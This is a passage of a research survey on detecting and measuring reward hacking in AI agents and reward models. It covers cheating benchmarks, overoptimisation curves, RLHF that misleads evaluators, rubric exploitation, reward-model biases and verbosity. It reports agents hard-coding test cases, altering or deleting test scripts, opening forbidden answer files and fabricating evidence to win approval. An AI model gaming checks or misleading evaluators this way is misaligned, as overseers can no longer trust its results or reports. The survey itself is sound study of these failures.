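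The team ran seven agents on three tasks, with three data sizes and two sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times. Two language models judged the 1,258 usable runs, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6).

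One set of instructions told agents that an improvement did not count if it depended on leakage, duplicates or similar shortcuts. This lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though that could be chance. The rule had a larger effect on what agents wrote. Among pairs of runs in which the agent submitted a hack under both sets of instructions, the share in which it questioned its own method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

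A held-out gap can also arise by luck. In the smallest coin-flip task, the visible test has only 20 cases, and someone guessing at random would score 65% or better about 13% of the time. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best will often score above 65%. The two judges disagreed most on this task, one flagging 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Even in runs that the judges considered honest, the hidden score was at least slightly worse than the visible score about 70% of the time, so a small gap is weak evidence of hacking. Large gaps are more convincing. On the prediction tasks, the median gap in error was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores, however, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. People who labelled 25 difficult cases without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with each judge on 19 of them.

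The method also misses hacks that produce correct answers. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 had to extract records from a large log but copied the answer from a leftover grading file. The answer was right, so a hidden test of correctness would have shown no gap, and the shortcut was visible only in the log of what the agent read.

### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

Researchers can also make a task impossible, so that passing proves the agent took a shortcut. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, does this by changing the tests for existing programming problems so that they are wrong or contradict one another. The altered test in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way. This method needs no judge and rarely flags an agent that followed the specification, but it misses an agent that tries to cheat and fails.

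How to interpret an agent's pass is more debatable. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, point out that in many of the ImpossibleBench hacks, the agent corrects a faulty test. This violates its instructions to leave the tests alone, but a developer might welcome the correction. Thaman adds that an impossible task measures whether a model can fabricate a pass, not how often it takes a shortcut when an honest solution exists.

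Phan and colleagues tested how much a task's obvious impossibility affects reward hacking. An existing chess evaluation asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play, and the agents could access a chess program. GPT-6 Astra used the program in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. The researchers then changed one sentence so that the instructions described a measure of chess ability "with other players", and the rates fell to 15% and 0%. With 20 games per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop for Astra is too large to explain by chance. An agent that receives an impossible request may reasonably conclude that the usual rules do not apply.

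### Planting an opportunity and recording what the agent does

Phan and colleagues therefore built CheatBench from tasks in which success appears possible. It covers ten categories, including mathematical research, writing, protein design, board games and software engineering. Each environment establishes that the user expects honest work, for instance by presenting the task as a job interview. It also contains a clue that leads to an opportunity to cheat, and defines which act counts as cheating, such as opening another candidate's answer. A failed attempt counts, but coming across the clue does not. In most categories, a language model or a program labels each run. The exception is sycophancy, where the score measures how far a model's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinion or interests.

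The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten category scores. Among nine current agents, Grok 4.7 had the highest score (77.9%) and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest (11.2%), while GPT-6 Astra scored 47%. The cheating rate was 74.6% in runs where agents voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested and 62.3% in the others. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

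A cheating rate of this kind combines two quantities:

P(cheats) = P(finds the opportunity) × P(acts on it, having found it)

An agent that finds 20% of the opportunities to cheat and takes 90% of those has the same 18% hacking rate as one that finds 90% and takes 20%. Better searching would raise the first agent's rate much more, because the second already finds most of the opportunities. Phan and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on 69 matched examples. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and also acted on a smaller share of those they found, so better searching explains only part of the newer models' higher rates. GPT-5 still cheated on 95% of the tasks that asked where a photograph was taken, but on only 5% of the protein tasks.

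A secure environment gives models fewer usable opportunities to hack the reward, but it may not change their tendency to act on one. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the evaluation code and verified each step, and the average exploit rate for the same models fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in task success.

CheatBench shares a weakness with the impossible tasks that its designers criticise. In several environments, honest work can't earn a favourable verdict. For example, the jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces, and the protein task accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. The agent has no obvious way to know this, so it has less reason than in those impossible tasks to think that the request is broken. But the scores still describe behaviour after repeated honest failure, which is probably more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use. A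 low score is also limited evidence of honesty, since the benchmark covers only the opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted.

### Detection by fixed rules

A designer who plants a shortcut can also write a rule that detects its use. Roth and colleagues define each hack as a function that returns 1 if an action in a given situation triggers the hack and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards. Their text games contain four kinds of shortcut: a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions and a file that can alter what the opponent sees. Across 21 games, twelve models exploited bugs in an average of 34.8% of trials, read hidden solutions in 12.7% and tampered with the opponent's view in 3.8%.

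Such a rule gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, but it can't establish why the agent acted. Roth and colleagues note that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak agent may trigger a bug by accident. Repetition helps separate these cases. In a series of word games with continuous memory, models that had exploited an opportunity once almost always did so again, which is hard to attribute to accident.

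Fixed rules also miss any exploit that their designers did not foresee. Thaman checked the rules in his benchmark by reading 50 runs they had flagged and 50 they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. With a sample of 50, however, hacks could still be present in nearly 6% of all unflagged runs, at 95% confidence. The real exploit rate may therefore be several per cent even when the measured rate is 0%, and Thaman describes his rates as lower bounds.

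An agent's written reasoning can sometimes supply what the rules lack. In models with visible reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits, often describing the exploit as a sensible way to save time. Checking the reasoning alone would have missed the other 28%.

### Hidden tests, file checks and judges against human review

Gabor and colleagues compared three methods of detecting reward hacking on the same runs. They gave 154 hard programming problems to OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each problem came in a folder with a testing script and all the test cases except a random 30%, up to ten per problem, which the researchers held back. They then read the 27 runs that had raised suspicion.

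Clear hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude hard-coded test cases in 2.1% of them and Codex in 0.7%, and Gemini altered the testing script once. In 20.7% of the problems, Claude also submitted heuristic solutions, which work for some kinds of input but do not solve the general problem. The researchers classified these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them as reward hacking would make Claude's rate roughly ten times as high.

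Each method made characteristic mistakes:

- **Hidden tests** flagged 14 programs that passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests. Most of its attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only the passing programs would have missed them.
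- **File checks** flagged any change to the tests. They caught several runs in which Gemini deleted the testing script after its correct program had already passed, apparently to tidy up. They can't detect hard-coded answers, which leave the test files untouched.
- **Language-model judges** did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no hack that the human reviewers had confirmed. On the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks.

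The result for judges rests on only 12 confirmed examples. GPT-5 missed two of them, or 16.7%, but the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Gabor and colleagues also did not review every program that all the methods had passed, so the figures could omit hacks that every method missed. They expect judges to do better on short contest problems than on large pieces of software, and they cite other researchers who had less success with the latter.

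A developer who wants to screen many programs without sending each one to a judge could run hidden tests first and have the judge review only the failures. Measuring how often a model tries to cheat also requires examining the failed attempts, preferably with a record of every file the agent read or changed.

### Do stronger models hack less?

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge test, had smaller held-out gaps. Thaman found that even models with very low exploit rates hacked more when tasks became harder. He made his tasks harder by adding data and checks and tightening limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually,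 but the rate rose in all 13 models.

These findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues compared different models on the same tasks, while Thaman compared the same models on different versions of the tasks. In the worked example at the start of this section, the share of shortcuts depends on how often honest attempts succeed, which is more often with a stronger model and less often on a harder task. Two other suites also provide evidence that difficulty matters. When Roth and colleagues made three games progressively harder, most models hacked more. In *BAITBENCH*, the hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers attribute this drop to honest patterns being easier to learn from more data.

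The findings do not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues' gap mostly reflects programs whose parts do not work together, rather than willingness to cheat, and stronger models write better programs. Deliberate exploits do not consistently decline as models get stronger. In Thaman's tests, o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and had an exploit rate of 11.8%, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and had a rate of 0.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed slightly more than either, with no recorded exploits. Capability alone therefore poorly predicts whether a model will take a shortcut, and a low exploit rate on easy tasks does not guarantee a low rate on hard ones.

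### Why suites disagree about the same model

Four models appear in both *BAITBENCH* and the games of Roth and colleagues, and the two suites rank them very differently.

| Model | Hacking rate in *BAITBENCH* | Average hacking rate in Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

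Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks like the worst of the four models in one suite and close to the best in the other. The suites offer different kinds of opportunity to cheat. Using a statistical leak in a dataset can resemble ordinary modelling, whereas opening a file that contains a puzzle's solution is more plainly cheating. Kimi's rate in the first suite is low because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%.

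The mix of tasks affects the average score even within one suite. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 11.2% on CheatBench is the average of 62% in mathematical research, 20% in biology, 10% in each of three other categories and 0% in the remaining five. Without mathematics, its average would be 5.6%. For a developer who wants to use the model for mathematical research, the 62% is more relevant than the average.

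Suites also count hacks differently. Roth and colleagues group three games into one trial and count the whole trial as hacked if a hack occurs in any of them. If a model hacked independently in 5% of games, about 14% of trials (1 − 0.95³) would count as hacked. BAITBENCH counts a hack only if it affects the agent's final solution, while CheatBench counts opening a forbidden answer even if the agent never uses it.

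Small changes in the setting can have effects as large as the differences between models. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. They also changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Muse Spark 1.3 moved from its developer's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate across nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, changing the harness made no significant difference to either model tested. Two models are therefore hard to compare unless both ran with the same tasks, instructions and harness.

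## When a person, a reward model or a rubric gives the reward

A researcher can check a coding model's reward against hidden tests. An essay, a medical explanation or an argument usually has no such tests, so its reward depends on an opinion, and checking that reward requires a reference, either a better opinion or a known right answer. The choice of reference largely determines how much the researcher can conclude when the reward differs from it.

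### The reward rises while quality peaks and falls

Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers used those choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

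They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This is overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gold score follows these curves:

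best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model's score is set to zero. The score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the gold score to 0.66, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the formula successfully predicted results that hadn't been used to choose it.

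Simple random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed around zero. An answer's expected gold score is then its proxy score multiplied by the gold score's share of the total variance. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2. The expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. A peak requires either a different kind of noise or a systematic error that the language model can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward, plus noise, plus a bias towards features such as verbosity and sycophancy. The language model can learn to exploit only the bias, because the noise is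 random.

Larger reward models and more preference data both led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger assistant gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

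*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It also notes that the same rise and fall occurs when developers optimise directly on preferences, so dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, does not remove the problem. The original experiment is also limited because it counts any flaw in the gold model as quality. More recent studies have compared rewards with known answers or with panels of stronger judges.

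### When people approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human preferences (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

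For each task, the researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model by imitation, then trained it further with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments from this kind of task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

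Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and nobody saw the same question twice. The answers were about as correct after the reinforcement learning as before it, but the evaluators judged them differently.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
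|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after. An evaluator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance with the task-specific reward model.

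Known answers make it possible to separate persuasion from capability. Let c be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

error rate = c·(1 − t) + (1 − c)·f

A more capable model raises c, while a more persuasive one can raise f without changing c. If c did not change, half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate gives the increase in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers. Half the difference, approval minus error rate, gives the increase in approved right answers. For programming, these increases are (14.3 + 14.4)/2 = 14.35 points and (14.3 − 14.4)/2 = −0.05 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers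 fell by 4.8, which a developer who looked only at approval would have recorded as a 6-point improvement.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the original reward was at fault, not the training algorithm. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training on the original reward than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain why they were misled. The models trained on the original reward tended to fabricate more convincing evidence and write less readable programs, which forced evaluators to rely on their own simple tests. In one case, the program written after this training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier program had passed 58.3%.

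The experiment has serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may largely explain a significant part of the findings. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward plausible arguments but had little basis for rewarding correct ones. The model being trained usually saw a passage cut so short that the answer was missing. When Chandna and colleagues corrected problems of this kind in one of the experiments, they did not find the original effect.

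When a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it can learn little from training except how to argue. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where developers would try to avoid both problems. Comparing approval with correctness is still a sound way to detect persuasion, and the same calculation would work in an experiment without these problems.

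### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", for a particular prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but the judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something important.

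In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured both failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on about 92% in both fields.

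The exploitation rate measures how much of the newly earned reward the panel considers undeserved:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. Suppose there are 100 criteria with equal weight. The training judge accepts 40 at one checkpoint, and the panel rejects 4 of them. At the next checkpoint, the training judge accepts the same 40 and 10 more, and the panel rejects 6 of the new ones. The exploitation rate is 6/10, or 60%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses an "overclaim fraction", which counts every criterion that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. In this example it would be (4 + 6)/100, or 10%. The exploitation rate gives an earlier warning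 that training has begun to reinforce the judge's mistakes, while the overclaim fraction better reflects their effect on the total score.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise is more informative than the level, because an error-prone judge sometimes gives different verdicts on two similar answers. Some of those differences will count as undeserved new credit even if training has taught the model nothing about the judge.

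Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, support the result for the weak judge. The model trained with that judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in exploitation under the weak judge.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave one of two required facts. In the second, it inferred a claim that the answer never made. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds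 of mistakes less often.

The panel judges agreed with medical experts about as well as the strong training judge they were checking. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance on passes and failures. Panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the strong training judge scored 80.2. The researchers describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three panel judges reject it. But the panel members agree with one another on more than 95% of criteria, so three rejections may partly reflect a shared mistake. This is most important for the strong judge, because some of its 15% to 21% exploitation rate could be panel error. The weak judge's result is more secure because that judge scored only 76.3 and because of the fall on HealthBench.

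Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average per token of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)]

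The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer the same way without the rubric as with it. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no useful signal to stop. The gap can help in deciding when to stop training, but it doesn't measure whether the rubric has the right criteria.

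### When the rubric favours a worse answer

To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear majority on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel favoured the trained model when using the rubric and the starting model when not.

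The judges without a rubric scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead or waste time. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average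 answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, but their claims were not necessarily less reliable. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The judges scored factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would tend to score lower. Verbosity may therefore explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy. The extra false claims are still harmful to a patient who has to act on the answer.

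The judges that scored without the rubric still had instructions. The researchers told them to score conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to false claims, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The experiment therefore compares two sets of priorities, and judges with different instructions might have penalized long answers less. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, the overall score fell by only 0.24. That is consistent with presence-heavy rubrics causing the problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the balance of criteria experimentally and did only one training run per configuration.

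Other researchers have tried changing the rubric or how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. It also describes *Rubric Dropout*, which removes a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the model does not keep optimising for the same list. This may make a particular list harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing penalty for false or irrelevant material.

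### Biases that remain in reward models

A reward model can have similar biases, but it has no written rubric to inspect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases by changing one feature of an answer at a time. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model based on DeBERTa. Four of the five were at or near the state of the art.

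The test for length bias used school mathematics problems with known answers. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a verbose version of the right answer (477 words). Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one. If length has no undue influence, accuracy should be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

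All five models showed a significant difference, but not all in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with answers of normal length, yet often chose the right answer when it was verbose. A test that used only verbose right answers would have made the model look capable when it was mainly responding to length. Several newer models were less accurate when the right answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A reward model should not prefer a wrong answer because it is shorter, even though a reader may reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem.

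Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to only the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. A sensible ranking would put a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Training an assistant against these reward models would instead encourage it to drop the hedge whether or not it knew the answer.

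To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
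| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. AllenAI's model has the highest rate of agreement with users who are right, but it also agrees with most of those who are wrong, so the second column alone would make it look better than it is. DeBERTa agrees at nearly the same rate in both cases, so its agreement is very weak evidence of whether the user is right.

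### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove some of these biases without retraining the reward models. Inside a reward model, each answer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, from which the last part of the model calculates the reward. To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged the activations for verbose right answers, subtracted the average for concise right answers, and scaled the result to length 1. If h is the activations for a new answer and p is this direction, the correction is:

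h′ = h − s·(p·h)·p

The product p·h measures how far the activations point in the length direction, and s sets the strength of the correction, which removes the length component completely at s = 1. Suppose the activations had two numbers, one for length and one for quality, and the reward was half the first plus the second. A long answer at (3, 4) would get a reward of 5.5, and a short one at (1, 4) would get 4.5. With the length component removed, both would get 4.

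The correction reduced several biases. On varied prompts outside the mathematics problems, the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In tests that selected the best of 64 answers, the average size of this correlation within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across the five models. On held-out mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The hedging correction made models more likely to prefer hedged answers when their own ranking was wrong, but they still preferred direct answers when it was right.

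The right correction strength depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between the confidence label that a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) and whether its answer was correct. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was below 0.06 for every model. The preference for confidence contained useful information as well as bias, and a stronger correction removed both. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose the strength.

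The method did not solve sycophancy. It could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with those who were right or causing other problems, probably because the model's representations of agreement and correctness overlap. Reward models also had a slight tendency to favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, and the researchers did not expect a simple correction to fix this either.

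Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The researchers accepted any loss under 5 percentage points, a generous margin given that the top five models on the leaderboard were only about 5 points apart. Most of their tests used questions with definite answers, and they did not train an assistant on the corrected rewards. Selecting from 64 existing answers is a much weaker test of a reward model than a long training run, which can produce new kinds of answers.

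### When two judges disagree

Using a separate judge to detect reward hacking creates another difficulty, because a change in the judge's score may reflect its preferences or inconsistency. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) examined this by comparing answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and classifying each change by the direction in which the reward model's score and the main judge's score moved. The main judge was a Claude model that rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

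| Reward model's score | Main judge's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation |

If only one score changed, the label was "mixed or ambiguous". A second judge, from OpenAI, rated the same answers. When the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, Abahana added a separate label, "evaluator gaming".

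Suppose the reward model's score rises between two checkpoints, while the Claude judge's rating falls from 7 to 6 and the OpenAI judge's rises from 6 to 7. This change counts as reward hacking if Claude is the main judge, but as stable alignment if the OpenAI model is. Averaging the two ratings would show no change in quality. The answer may have become longer in a way that raised one judge's rating and lowered the other's, or either rating may have shifted slightly by chance. "Evaluator gaming" is a rather strong name for this pattern, since the disagreement does not show that the model learned to exploit either judge.

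Abahana trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, with several methods. PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate of reward hacking, with 37 of 256 changes (14.5%) meeting the definition. In the same setting, the judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 24 changes (9.4%). A change can have both labels, so the judges' disagreement could account for up to 24 of these apparent hacks. In at least 13 of the 37, the second judge's score did not move the other way.

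Random variation could also produce much of the pattern. Both the reward and the main judge's rating changed in 120 of the 256 cases: 26 were stable alignment, 37 reward hacking, 27 collapse and 30 under-alignment. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, we would expect about 30 cases in each category. Thirty-seven is not far enough above 30 to rule out chance. The classification also set almost no minimum size for a change, so one point on a ten-point scale was enough.

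Average scores can also hide real problems. In 3 of Abahana's 12 settings, no comparison of checkpoint averages met the definition of reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. But the small changes that cause false alarms are also more common in individual prompts, so finding more cases there is not necessarily an advantage. Having each judge rate each answer several times would show how much its scores vary for the same answer. A fall in score that is larger than this variation, and that a second judge or a human reader confirms, is much better evidence of reward hacking than a difference in sign.

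## What verbosity is and how training produces it

An answer is verbose to the extent that it contains words the reader could do without, so a long answer isn't verbose if the question needs the length. In the rubric experiment, training made medical answers much longer, and judges who weren't given the rubric scored them lower for conciseness, which length alone would not have justified.

### Four things that a word count can confuse

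An answer is padded if it has more words than its content needs, whatever its length, and a model that pads habitually is verbose. Length bias is a fault in scoring, where a judge or reward model favours longer (or shorter) answers when content is equal. Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer and that users usually don't read. A model might generate 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then reply with a single number. The reasoning takes time and costs money, but the reply is not verbose.

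*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) calls a response verbose if fewer tokens could express the same meaning. By this definition, a three-sentence answer is verbose if its last sentence repeats a caveat from its first, while a ten-page proof is not verbose if every step supports the conclusion.

A very short answer can still be bad. Suppose a user asks whether they can freeze soup in a glass jar, and the model replies "Yes". The user also needed to know that soup expands as it freezes and can crack a full jar. The reply isn't verbose, but it is inadequate, and a developer who measured only brevity would give it full marks.

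The compression test also misses irrelevant facts. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model adds Canberra's population, deleting the population changes the meaning, so the answer passes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) instead compares each answer with a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that raters still consider correct, clear and sufficient. This standard keeps the warning about the jar but excludes Canberra's population. What counts as sufficient depends on the reader, since a student may need steps in a proof that a specialist would skip.

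### Raters often prefer the longer answer

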